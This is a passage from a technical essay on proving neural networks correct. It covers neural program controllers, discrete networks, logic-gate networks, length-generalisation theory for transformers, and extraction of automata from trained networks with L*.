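The trained network took the correct steps on all 20,181 sums in the verification set. Because the set covers every case, this proves that the network can add numbers with any number of digits. If the sums had been random, passing them all would only have shown, by the earlier 3/n rule, that the error rate on similar sums was below about 0.015%.

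### What recursion changed

The researchers trained a recursive and a non-recursive network for each task, using the same problems for both:

| Task | Training examples | Without recursion | With recursion | Verification set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 sums of up to 3 digits | No errors found up to 5,000 digits | No errors found up to 5,000 digits | 20,181 sums |
| Bubble sort | 100 lists of up to 2 numbers | 6.7% right at length 3, 0% at length 8 | 100% right up to length 90 | None for this version |
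| Topological sort | 6 graphs of 5 or 7 points | No errors found up to 120 points | No errors found up to 120 points | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4 lists of 5 numbers | 73.3% right at length 11, 0% at length 70 | 100% right up to length 70 | One list of 10 numbers |

(Topological sort puts the points of a graph in an order that follows its arrows.)

The two networks did equally well on the addition tests. But when both were trained on just five single-digit sums, only the recursive network could add long numbers whose digit pairs all came from those sums. For example, it could add 822 + 233 if the training sums included 8 + 2 and 2 + 3.

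Partial recursion wasn't enough for bubble sort. The full version has three recursive calls, and a network with only one of them correctly sorted 23% of 30 random lists of three numbers and none of 30 random lists of eight.

Cai and colleagues had to change the bubble sort network before they could verify it. The original network received the numbers themselves, which made V unnecessarily large. The new one received only information such as which of two numbers was larger, and one list of ten numbers was enough to verify it. This also made the rule more general, because the network could now sort anything that has an order. They simplified quicksort too, because an earlier version had done just as well in tests but its cases were too complicated to work out.

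### What the proof depends on

The theorem shows that the network follows the reference program, so it proves the network correct only if that program is correct. This is similar to Soar's standard, where a learned rule has to reproduce the agent's own reasoning, including any mistakes.

The proof also depends on the code around the network being correct. If that code moved a pointer to the wrong column or failed to reset the hidden state, the sum could be wrong even though the controller had passed every test. In bubble sort, the code also counts the passes through the list and signals when to stop.

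Training is also demanding because the network learns from execution traces, which record every program call and return, not just the question and answer. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) replaces these traces with tests of whether each program in a library has produced its intended result. This makes training data easier to produce, but proving the network correct with Cai and colleagues' method would still require a reference program for comparison.

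*Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction* (Xiao, Liao and Yuan, 2018) reduces how much has to be verified. Its controller learns only four general patterns: doing things in order, choosing between two options, repeating an action, and splitting a problem into smaller ones. Small classifiers called detectors check yes-or-no conditions in the task, such as whether a pointer has reached the end of a list. Once the controller is verified, its weights stay fixed, and each new task needs only new detectors. Xiao et al. count 123 test inputs for verifying bubble sort this way, compared with 2,078 for the six subprograms in the earlier design.

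A more basic limitation is that the controller's observations must come from a small set. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not work if the network took handwritten digits or speech as input. Each digit can be written in too many ways for any verification set to cover them all.

### Removing the memory

In *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020) removed the hidden state rather than resetting it. Their sorting network chooses each step using only the current relative positions of four pointers and some comparisons between the numbers near them. After training on lists of 10 to 20 numbers, it correctly sorted all 100 test lists of 1,000 numbers each. A network that received comparisons between every pair of numbers in the list failed on every test list of 40 numbers.

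The network's design might make it possible to prove the network correct, though the researchers didn't do so. They estimate 28^(3.48 × 10^10) possible programs of this kind. The network chooses from 28 instructions, so the exponent should be the number of different inputs it could receive, or about 35 billion. At a million inputs per second, comparing the network with its teacher on all of them would take less than ten hours.

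However, Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to find sorting methods that took fewer steps than the teacher's. A network that improves on its teacher will sometimes take different steps, so we can't verify it by checking that its steps match the teacher's. We'd have to prove that the new method always leaves the list in order.

### Keeping a memory with finitely many states

A network can also keep its memory and still be checked case by case if that memory has only finitely many states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained networks to imitate classic algorithms while restricting them to a fixed set of states. The networks got perfect test scores, and the design let the researchers prove that the learned algorithms were correct on any data. Training still required examples of how each algorithm moves between states.

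In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) continued their earlier work on networks that read and write on a grid, but needed less information for training. The training examples show what an expert program reads and writes and where it moves, but not its internal states.

In one of their designs, the network has a table for each symbol it can read, giving the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Similar tables determine what the network writes and how it moves. Gradient descent adjusts all of these probabilities. The researchers then continue training with a penalty that is zero only when one option in each set has a probability of 1. Finally, they keep only the most likely option in each set, which leaves an ordinary finite-state machine that operates on the grid.

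The researchers proved that machines produced in this way add and multiply binary numbers of any length. Another machine can simulate any Turing machine that works on binary inputs. It came from a network with 12,720 weights, trained on 150 examples with inputs of up to five symbols. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the proofs. The researchers checked them and wrote programs to verify the finite list of transitions that the proofs depend on.

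However, this kind of network was harder to train. It couldn't fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic, although the group's more flexible networks could.

The proofs also apply to the finite-state machines, not directly to the networks that produced them. A trained network gives a tiny probability to the wrong states, and because nothing resets its memory, these errors could build up. Suppose each step moved one ten-millionth of the right state's probability to wrong states, and none of it returned. Adding two 5,000-digit binary numbers made up only of 1s takes about 50 million steps, after which less than 1% of the probability would still be on the right state.

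Several networks passed tests of this length, so their errors didn't accumulate harmfully. To extend the proof to inputs of every length, Papazov and colleagues have to assume that the total error always stays below a fixed limit, an assumption they tested but didn't prove. Running the finite-state machine instead of the network gives the full guarantee without this assumption.

### Learning logic programs by gradient descent

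Differentiable inductive logic programming applies a similar idea to if-then rules. In 2018, Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette introduced a system that lists candidate rules and gives each one a weight. It applies the rules repeatedly to the known facts and gives each conclusion a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then changes the weights so the conclusions better match the examples. After training, we can read the rules with the highest weights as a logic program.

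Converting the weights to definite rules can change the system's answers. Suppose the system gives a weight of 0.9 to the rule "if X is even, then X + 2 is even". Starting from 0, it must apply this rule ten times to conclude that 20 is even. If each application multiplies the truth value by 0.9, that conclusion gets a truth value of about 0.35. The conclusion becomes true if we keep the rule and discard its weight. The conversion helps here, but it could make the answers worse if the system had spread its weight across several rules that only worked well together.

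The resulting program is short enough to read, so someone could try to prove it correct by induction, as with the two rules for addition.

The main obstacle is the number of candidate rules. To keep it manageable, Evans and Grefenstette allowed only short rules about relations between at most two things. In 2019, Ali Payani and Faramarz Fekri proposed giving a weight to each possible condition instead of each complete rule. Twenty possible conditions can be combined in about a million ways, but choosing which ones to include in a rule takes only 20 weights.

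### Transformers that convert to programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), by Dan Friedman and colleagues, describes how to train a transformer, called a Transformer Program, that can be converted exactly into a program people can read. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains how the design makes this possible. A Transformer Program stores different kinds of information in separate variables, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes them in the same list of numbers. Each variable has a limited number of values, and each part of the network reads particular variables.

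Gradient descent can't directly choose which variable to read, because there is nothing halfway between one variable and another. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a probability distribution over the possible choices, then convert it into definite choices. Each part of the network becomes a short piece of code or a lookup table. For example, a part that reads two variables with ten values each needs a table with 100 entries.

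Because this conversion is exact, anything we prove about the program's output also applies to the discrete network. But Friedman and colleagues didn't prove that their learned programs were correct. They found that the programs could be complicated and unintuitive, and that training had difficulty with longer inputs. For many tasks, they could write a Transformer Program by hand that would get every answer right, but their training method couldn't find one.

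*Weights to Code* (2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, which keeps different functions in separate parts of the network, and then looks for short formulas that match what those parts do. The resulting program should be simpler and easier to understand. But because this method no longer translates the network piece by piece, someone would have to prove separately that the program and the network always agree.

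### Networks made of logic gates

A logic-gate network replaces the usual multiplications and additions with operations on true and false values, such as AND and OR. Each gate has two inputs and can perform one of 16 operations on them. The connections between gates are random and stay fixed during training, while gradient descent chooses the operation for each gate.

To make this possible, every gate begins as a weighted mixture of all 16 operations. For example, if a gate's mixture is 90% AND and 10% OR, its output for the inputs 1 and 0 is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. After training, each gate keeps only the operation with the largest weight, so the gate in this example becomes an AND gate and its output for the same inputs is exactly 0.

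Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used these networks for tasks such as predicting people's income from census data. They measured accuracy after the conversion, so their results reflect any accuracy lost in it. On most of the datasets, even their smallest networks were at least as accurate as the conventional networks in an earlier verification study.

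One property the researchers checked was fairness. If two people differ only in ethnicity and the network is confident enough about one of them, it should give both the same label. The researchers turned two copies of the network into one large logical formula, then used a satisfiability solver to search for a pair of people who would violate this property. A proof that no such pair exists covers all possible pairs, including people unlike anyone in the dataset, so it is broader than a proof of robustness around one example. The result applies exactly to the finished circuit, because the circuit contains only true and false values and has no rounding errors.

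The networks were small, with 7 to 16 input features and three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. The researchers searched for the lowest confidence level at which each network was fair. For four of the five datasets, they verified every network within the eight-hour limit. For the fifth, which concerned credit applications, they couldn't finish verifying most networks with more than 100 gates per layer in that time. Logic gates therefore simplify the solver's task but don't remove the worst-case difficulty described in the previous section.

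Some of the results also guarantee very little. Kresse and colleagues separately tested whether a network's label would stay the same when its numerical inputs changed slightly. For one income dataset, when they allowed larger changes, they could prove this only at confidence levels that no input reached, so the property held only because it never applied to anyone. They checked for this problem and marked the affected results.

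### Does this give up what makes networks useful?

The earlier objection about tasks that no one can fully specify also applies here. If we already have a correct program for addition, training a network to copy it gives us nothing new.

This is a strong objection to Cai and colleagues' method as a practical way to build software, because the proof always requires a reference program. It is weaker for logic-gate networks, which can be trained on labelled examples without anyone knowing the full rule. For the kinds of tables Kresse and colleagues used, making the network easier to verify seems to have reduced accuracy little or not at all. But the researchers could prove only partial properties such as fairness, not correctness.

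These restrictions don't necessarily prevent a network from representing complicated algorithms. Papazov and colleagues' networks, for example, can simulate any computer program. But training often fails to find the right discrete rule, as with Transformer Programs and decimal arithmetic. Better training methods might therefore make these designs more practical.

Extending them to images and speech would be much harder. One could use an ordinary network for perception and a verified controller for everything after it. If the first network recognised each handwritten digit with 99% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would read all 20 digits in a sum of two ten-digit numbers correctly about 82% of the time. The controller would always correctly add the digits it received. This is still useful, since any wrong answer must come from a misread digit or the surrounding code, but the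 proof covers only part of the system.

Language raises a similar problem. *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller trained to turn simple commands into actions by operating a stack. It learned without execution traces and got every test question right in four domains. But the controller reads whole sequences of words from its stack and memory, and if these can be any length, the list of cases to check is infinite.

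Their design also shows how flexibility can conflict with verification. Without limits on its instructions, the controller could read a whole command and then write the answer in one step. It could then do anything an ordinary network can, but the stack would no longer break the problem into smaller parts. The researchers therefore had to make training favour solutions that used the stack to divide the problem.

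Even then, a simpler version of the controller generalised perfectly in only two out of five runs. In the others, when given "jump around right thrice", it could repeat "right" three times instead of the whole movement, producing 16 actions instead of 24. A controller with this fault could still get every training example right, because none contained that combination of words.

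## Can theory show that training will reach a rule that holds at every length?

Verification after training has to be repeated for each new network. A theorem showing that gradient descent on a certain task always ends with the right rule could cover every network trained that way. Much of the work towards such a theorem concerns length generalisation, which means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. The rules of addition and sorting are the same at every length, so we know exactly what a network should do on longer inputs, which it can't have seen in training.

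If we leave out the numbers that encode each token's position, a transformer can process strings of any length with the same weights, so one set of weights could in principle be right at every length. The theory has to show that such a set exists and that training finds it.

### Programs that a transformer can run

RASP, which Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's feed-forward and attention layers. A RASP program has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

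C-RASP is a more limited version that gathers information from other positions only by counting. A program can test which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far that pass a test, add and compare counts, and combine the answers with "and" and "not". This program checks whether a string has more a's than b's:

A(i) = the number of a's up to position i
B(i) = the number of b's up to position i
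accept if A(i) > B(i) at the last position

For the string abaab, the final counts are 3 and 2, so the program accepts. A transformer can make the same decision with one attention layer that attends equally to every position. The layer computes the proportion of a's, here 60%, which the transformer then compares with a half.

Checking that brackets match takes a second round of counting. At each position, the program first compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. It then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and accepts if that count is zero and the two totals are equal at the end. The majority program has depth one and the bracket program has depth two.

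### The conjecture and its evidence

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length. The solution must be short in RASP-L, their restricted version of RASP, in which a program can compare positions or move to the next one but can't do other arithmetic with them. The training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that, like Kripke's "quus", fits the examples but fails beyond them.

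In their experiments, transformers that learned to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 60 tokens were almost perfect on sequences of 150 tokens. Transformers trained to sort, find the most common symbol or copy strings without repeated symbols also worked on inputs longer than those in training. The researchers had short RASP-L programs for all four tasks, but none for addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols. On addition and parity, the transformers did no better than chance once the inputs were five tokens longer than in training.

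More convincingly, the researchers used the conjecture to make hard tasks easier. They marked matching digits with the same letter and had the transformer write sums from the last digit to the first, which allows a shorter program. Most transformers trained on sums of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every column. With the digits in the usual order, transformers showed no length generalisation on the same test until the researchers put many more long carries in the training data. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) instead let the transformer repeat its layers more times on harder problems, which improved length generalisation on addition, parity and copying.

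Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour. They don't expect perfect accuracy at every length, and they don't claim that the weights carry out the short program, though later work has recovered short programs from some small transformers (see the next section). *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that a large transformer with random weights starts with a chaotic mixture of many computations, so a short program's existence doesn't mean that training will find it easily.

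### A theorem about ever longer training strings

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length n, among the transformers that can read up to n tokens and are right on every input of up to n/2 tokens, the learner picks one with close to the lowest possible penalty. The penalty rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the precision and size of the weights, and the amount of attention between distant positions.

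Suppose a C-RASP program solves the task at every length. The program may also use positions in limited ways, such as looking at the previous symbol or checking whether a position is even. The theorem guarantees that once the training strings are longer than some length N₀, every transformer the learner picks is right on all inputs it can read, including those twice as long as its training strings.

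The proof works by elimination. The penalty stays below a fixed limit, so the chosen transformers can carry out only finitely many algorithms. Each incorrect one makes its first mistake at some length, so once the training strings are long enough to reveal all of those mistakes, only correct algorithms are left.

Majority and matching brackets have C-RASP programs, so the theorem covers them. Parity does not have one, and neither does a simple version of the flip-flop task, which transformers also struggled with.

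Huang and colleagues used a communication argument to show that copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers are also outside the theorem. In the argument, Alice has the first half of a string and Bob has the second. If the theorem covers a transformer, Alice can send Bob a message that lets him work out everything the transformer computes on his half, and the message's length grows only logarithmically with the string's length. But if Bob's half must be a copy of Alice's, and hers is a million random bits, he needs all million of them. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. Because the logarithm grows so much more slowly than the length, the message is too short once the string is long enough.

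Experiments fitted the prediction, although the theorem doesn't prove that transformers must fail on these tasks. The researchers trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 simple languages and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found C-RASP programs, and failed on languages for which no program exists. This is good evidence for the prediction on moderately longer strings, but not at every length. The researchers also chose training settings that worked on strings of up to 100 symbols, so the length generalisation didn't come from the training data alone.

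The theorem's main gap is that it gives no estimate of N₀, so we don't know whether training on strings of 50 symbols is enough or whether it would take strings of a million. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that guarantees for C*-RASP, a related language, also describe what happens as the training inputs keep growing.

### How long do the training strings have to be?

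Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, looked for the training length that guarantees a learner will find the true rule. Their learner receives the correct label for every string up to length N and returns the simplest rule that fits. Suppose we know that the true rule has complexity at most c. The learner will always find it if N is large enough that any two different rules within that limit disagree on at least one training string. If N is smaller, two rules can fit all the same labels, and no learner can tell which is right.

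For finite automata, N = 2c − 2 is enough, where c is the number of states. We can treat two automata with c states each as one machine with 2c states, and group together states that accept the same strings up to a given length. The empty string separates accepting states from rejecting ones, which gives two groups. Each time we allow strings to be one symbol longer, either at least one group splits or none ever will again. There can't be more than 2c groups, so the splitting ends by length 2c − 2.

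Parity needs two states, one for an even number of 1s and one for an odd number. The formula gives N = 2, so the labels of the seven binary strings with up to two symbols are enough to identify parity. Transformers struggle with parity even when trained on far longer strings.

Using every string up to length N quickly becomes impractical. For an automaton with 20 states, N is 38, and there are about 550 billion binary strings up to that length. Symbolic learners such as L* need far fewer because they choose their strings. They need strings that reach each state and follow each transition, plus endings that tell the states apart. For binary strings, this takes at most (2c + 1)(c − 1) examples, which is 779 for 20 states. For parity, five examples are enough: the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. Only one automaton with two or fewer states fits their labels.

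Both numbers depend on a limit on the number of states. Without one, some larger automaton will always fit the same examples and differ on a longer string. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner can still eventually settle on the right rule by trying rules in a fixed order and keeping the first that fits, but in general there is no way to tell when it has succeeded.

The required length is much greater for some other kinds of rule:

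| Kind of rule | Measure of complexity | Training length that is enough | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | c states | 2c − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| A simple form of C-RASP with depth one | Constants up to T | Grows as T² | Chen and colleagues |
| A restricted form of C-RASP with depth two | Constants up to T, K counts in the first layer | T to a power that grows with K | Chen and colleagues |
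| Context-free grammars | Length of the description | No computable limit | Chen and colleagues |
| All C-RASP, even at depth two | Length of the program | No computable limit | Yang and colleagues |
| C-RASP that counts only up to fixed thresholds | Length of the program | Exponential | Yang and colleagues |

Context-free grammars describe nested structures, such as the expressions in a programming language. No formula can give a sufficient length for these grammars. If one could, we could decide whether any two of them describe the same strings by comparing them on every string up to that length, and computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can always decide this.

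Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent. Their proof turns equations into strings. For x × y = z, the number of times each symbol appears in the string is the value of that variable. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string begins with two x's, followed by three sections that each contain two z's and one y. Extra marker symbols let a C-RASP program check that every section has the right number of z's by comparing counts. Combining such checks gives a program that accepts some string only if a whole system of equations has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can always decide whether such a solution exists, so none can always decide whether the program is equivalent to one that rejects every string.

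The same result holds for transformers with two or more layers if their attention can become more precise as the input grows. But this is a worst-case result, so a particular task, such as majority, can still need only short strings. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) also gives limits for certain transformers with one or two layers. Yang and colleagues say these limits don't conflict with their proof, because the two-layer limit requires the transformer's internal functions to change smoothly, and simulating C-RASP seems to need sudden jumps.

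### Fixed precision makes the length finite

Real computers store each number with a fixed number of bits. Yang and colleagues showed that a transformer with fixed precision throughout can count only up to some threshold, and that an exponential training length is then enough and, in the worst case, necessary. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits can accept exactly the strings with at least 2^p a's. At 16 bits, it gives the same answers as a transformer that always rejects on every string shorter than 65,536 symbols.

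If the learner needed every string of an exponential length, it would need a doubly exponential number of examples. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, reduced this number to a single exponential. They proved that if two such programs differ, they differ on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a repeated 65,536 times", so the learner needs only the strings with short descriptions.

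Their result may also explain an awkward case for the C-RASP theory. If we allow at most 50 a's in a string, a C-RASP program can check whether their number is even, yet transformers still fail to generalise. For this task, the new limit on the number of examples grows exponentially with the permitted number of a's. It grows much more slowly for checking whether there are more than a certain number of a's, and transformers do better on that task. But these are upper limits on the number of examples needed, so they can't show by themselves that a transformer needs that many.

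Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, considered a learner that sees only a random sample of strings. They proved that if two fixed-precision transformers without position encodings agree on every string up to a certain length C, which can be computed from the transformers' sizes, then they agree on every string.

Suppose the learner sees N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s symbols. With high probability, its error rate on longer random strings is at most:

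B / (N × a(K))

Here B depends mainly on the sizes of the transformers, and a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K tries, if each succeeds with probability 1/s. If C = 20 and the alphabet has two symbols (s = 2), then at K = 20 every try has to succeed, so a(K) is about one in a million. At K = 40 it is about 56%. Doubling the length from 20 to 40 therefore improves the guarantee as much as having 590,000 times as many strings. Making the strings even longer would improve it by less than a factor of two, because a(K) can't exceed 1.

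Like the earlier bounds on average error, this one doesn't rule out failures on rare strings.

### Gradient descent may choose a different rule

The learners in these proofs search much better than any real training method. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the smallest automaton is NP-hard, so we shouldn't expect a fast procedure like gradient descent to do it every time. They study the simplest rule partly because gradient descent is difficult to analyse, even for two-layer networks.

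Henry and colleagues get somewhat closer. One of their learners draws weights at random until it finds a network that fits the examples. This favours rules that many settings of the weights can produce, and researchers think gradient descent favours them too. But gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step, and it could stop at a rule that random sampling would almost never find.

It is also unclear what "simplest" should mean for a trained network. Parity is one of the simplest rules for an automaton but has no C-RASP program. Even if gradient descent always favoured simple rules, we would need to know which language to use to measure their simplicity. Zhou and colleagues found a small example in which RASP-L correctly predicted a transformer's behaviour but polynomial degree, another popular measure of simplicity, did not.

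Yang and colleagues argue that if a task is hard for a perfect learner with every example, it must be even harder for gradient descent with only a sample. I think this is right for guarantees about a whole class of rules, since no learner can distinguish two rules that fit the same data. The conclusion doesn't follow for each individual rule, because gradient descent may happen to reach the correct one. In practice, length generalisation often depends on the initial weights and the step size. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols may work on strings of up to 150, but they eventually get worse as the strings grow, even when they are large enough to represent the correct rule.

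### Proofs about gradient descent itself

Some proofs follow the actual training updates, usually for small networks. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2023) analyses a two-layer ReLU network with a fixed input size. The analysis assumes that the initial weights are random but arranged so that the network outputs zero, and that each step uses a fresh batch of random examples.

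In the simplest version, gradient descent updates the first layer once and then trains only the second. After T steps with n examples each, the network will with high probability have reached, at some step, an average loss no higher than:

the best loss possible with this first layer + a term proportional to 1/T + a term proportional to 1/√n

The best loss here is the lowest that any second layer can reach with weights within a fixed limit. Reducing the middle term to a tenth takes ten times as many steps, while reducing the last term by the same factor takes a hundred times as many examples per step. The first term depends on whether the first layer has learned useful features from a single update.

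For parity, theory can show that training will reach a rule that holds at every length. Suppose there are five bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. This product is their parity, since it is −1 when exactly one of them is −1. Consider a ReLU that adds all five bits with equal weights, so it is active when most of them are +1. The update to each weight is proportional to the average of the label times that bit, counting only inputs where the ReLU is active. Over all 32 inputs, this average is 3/16 for each of the first two bits and −1/16 for each of the other three. So the first update moves the two relevant weights three times as far as the others, and in the opposite direction.

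This signal weakens quickly as the hidden rule involves more bits. With 101 bits and the same kind of ReLU, it is 99 times weaker for the parity of four bits than for the parity of two, so it would take almost 10,000 times as many examples to distinguish it from random noise.

Shi and colleagues' main theorem allows both layers to keep changing. It gives a width, a number of steps and a number of examples that are enough to get within ε of the best network built from the directions that early gradients point in. This width grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε can take 16 times as many ReLUs. The researchers use the theorem to prove guarantees for parity on more kinds of data than earlier proofs covered.

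These guarantees cover average loss on inputs of one size. A network with 101 inputs can't take a string of 102 bits as input, so the theorem doesn't address length generalisation. Huang and colleagues mention one proof that does, by Wang and colleagues in 2024, but it covers a single task in which the network selects particular tokens. Addition is much harder to analyse, and real transformers use several layers and more complicated versions of gradient descent.

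### What this means for one trained network

Suppose someone proved that 99% of runs of a training procedure for addition produce a network that is correct at every length. This would be a strong reason to use that procedure. But our network could come from the other 1%, and the theorem wouldn't help us find out whether it did. We would also have to check that our training run met the theorem's assumptions, such as using fresh random examples at every step.

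The result about agreement up to length C is more useful here, because it doesn't depend on how the network was trained. If we have a correct transformer of the right kind, we can compare the trained network with it on every string up to length C. If they agree on all of them, the trained network is correct at every length. Cai and colleagues used recursion to reduce infinitely many inputs to a finite list of cases, and fixed precision allows the same reduction here.

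For two symbols and C = 20, the list would contain about two million strings, which a computer could check easily. But C is likely to be far larger than 20 for practical networks, and even C = 100 would mean checking about 2.5 × 10^30 strings. Henry and colleagues show that any such limit must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the network's arithmetic can represent, which is about 65,000 for a 16-bit format.

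## Can a symbolic rule be extracted from a trained network, and does it match the network?

When it would take too long to check a network on every string up to the required length, we can try to replace the network with something small enough for a person to check case by case, such as a 20-state automaton or a three-line program. We first have to extract the automaton or program from the trained weights, and then show that it behaves like the network.

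Researchers were extracting rules from networks in the 1990s. TREPAN, a program by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, built a decision tree (a series of simple tests on the input) that imitated a trained network. TREPAN could generate new inputs and run the network to label them, so it could produce as many examples as it needed. One measure of such a tree is its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same output as the network.

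Fidelity measures how often an extracted rule agrees with the network, while accuracy measures how often it is correct. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test examples correctly. A decision tree that copies all its answers, including the ten mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Another tree might make only five mistakes, all on examples that the network gets right. It is 95% accurate, but its fidelity is only 85% because it disagrees with the network on those five examples and on the ten that the network gets wrong. The second tree is therefore a better classifier but a worse description of the network.

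### Learning an automaton from queries

A decision tree works for inputs with a fixed list of features. For strings of any length, a finite automaton is a more natural choice, and the L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, can learn one. It uses membership queries to label particular strings and equivalence queries to check a proposed automaton. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher (whatever answers the queries) must return a counterexample.

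Suppose the teacher is a network trained to accept binary strings with an odd number of 1s. L* records the network's answers in an observation table. Each row is a string, and each column is an ending that L* adds to it. At first the only ending is the empty string.

1. L* queries the empty string, 0 and 1. The network rejects the first two and accepts 1, so 1 must lead to a second state.
2. L* explores the second state by querying 10, which the network accepts, and 11, which it rejects. Both answers match rows already in the table, so L* doesn't need a third state yet.
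3. L* proposes a two-state automaton in which reading 0 changes nothing and reading 1 switches to the other state.
4. L* makes an equivalence query. If the network has learned parity, the automaton is correct and L* stops.

These are the same five strings that were enough to identify parity in the previous section. But there we knew that the rule needed at most two states. L* is not given this bound, so it depends on the equivalence query.

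Suppose the network has learned to accept strings with exactly one 1. It gives the same answers for the first five strings. The teacher could return 111 as a counterexample, since the automaton accepts it and the network rejects it.

L* uses the counterexample to find two strings that it has wrongly treated as equivalent. The automaton is in the same state after the empty string as after 11. But if we add a 1 to each, we get 1, which the network accepts, and 111, which it rejects. L* therefore adds the ending 1 to the table and fills in the new entries:

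| String | With no ending | With the ending 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reject | Accept | No 1s so far |
| 0 | Reject | Accept | No 1s so far |
| 1 | Accept | Reject | One 1 so far |
| 10 | Accept | Reject | One 1 so far |
| 11 | Reject | Reject | Two or more 1s |
| 110 | Reject | Reject | Two or more 1s |
| 111 | Reject | Reject | Two or more 1s |

The rows now fall into three groups, which gives a three-state automaton that matches the network on every string. L* found it from the labels of only 11 different strings. The automaton describes the rule the network learned, and comparing it with the two-state parity automaton shows exactly how that rule differs from the one the network's designers wanted.

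Each counterexample adds at least one state, so if a network behaves like a 20-state automaton, L* will find that automaton within 20 proposals, as long as the teacher answers every equivalence query correctly.

### A recurrent network as the teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to recurrent networks. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are much harder, because the network's memory is a list of numbers that can take an enormous number of values, and no general method can verify every recurrent network on strings of every length. The researchers therefore built a teacher that answers equivalence queries approximately.

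The teacher divides the network's possible memories into regions and treats each region as one state of a second automaton. It starts with a single region. It explores the second automaton alongside the one L* has proposed until the two conflict, then runs the network on the strings involved. If L*'s automaton is wrong about one of them, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the second automaton is too coarse, so the teacher splits one of its regions and tries again.

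Every counterexample is genuine, because the teacher has run the network on it. But even if the two automata agree, both could differ from the network. In one experiment, the teacher accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. The researchers also set a time limit, after which they used L*'s latest proposal even if the teacher hadn't accepted it.

The method worked well when the network had learned a simple rule. It recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages, which need at most five states, in under two seconds. In 36 of another 54 experiments, which used randomly generated languages, it recovered the exact language used to train the network.

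An older method, published by Christian Omlin and Lee Giles in 1996, divides the range of each number in a network's memory into equal intervals. With 50 numbers and only two intervals for each, there are about 10^15 regions. When Weiss and colleagues tried this method on their networks, it didn't produce a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete ones often had more than 60,000 states.

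L* also found mistakes in networks with perfect test scores. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, L* found that the network accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no mistakes in 400 seconds.

The researchers couldn't extract a useful automaton from this network. The largest one L* produced had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. They suspect the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent. The search was still worthwhile because it exposed the network's mistakes.

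Another network learned to recognise balanced brackets in strings that also contained letters. No finite automaton can do this at every depth of nesting, because it would need a different state for each depth. At first, each counterexample extended L*'s automaton by one level of nesting. The ninth counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings.

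### Does a model merge and separate the right states?

Weiss and colleagues' teacher relies on the network having one memory that it updates after each symbol. A transformer works differently, since its attention layers can use every earlier token directly. But if we already know the correct automaton, we can test whether a transformer behaves like it without extracting an automaton from the transformer.

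Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed two tests of this kind, which compare the continuations that a model allows after different sequences:

- The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The model should allow exactly the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states. The model should allow different continuations, and they should be the right ones.

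L* separates states similarly, by looking for an ending that the network accepts after one string but not after another. In the main experiments, a model "allows" a continuation if it gives every token of the continuation a probability above 1%.

Checking only the next token can miss very large errors. One example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where the players drop discs until the board is full. A model that chose columns at random, without using the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full. Yet it could not distinguish any two positions.

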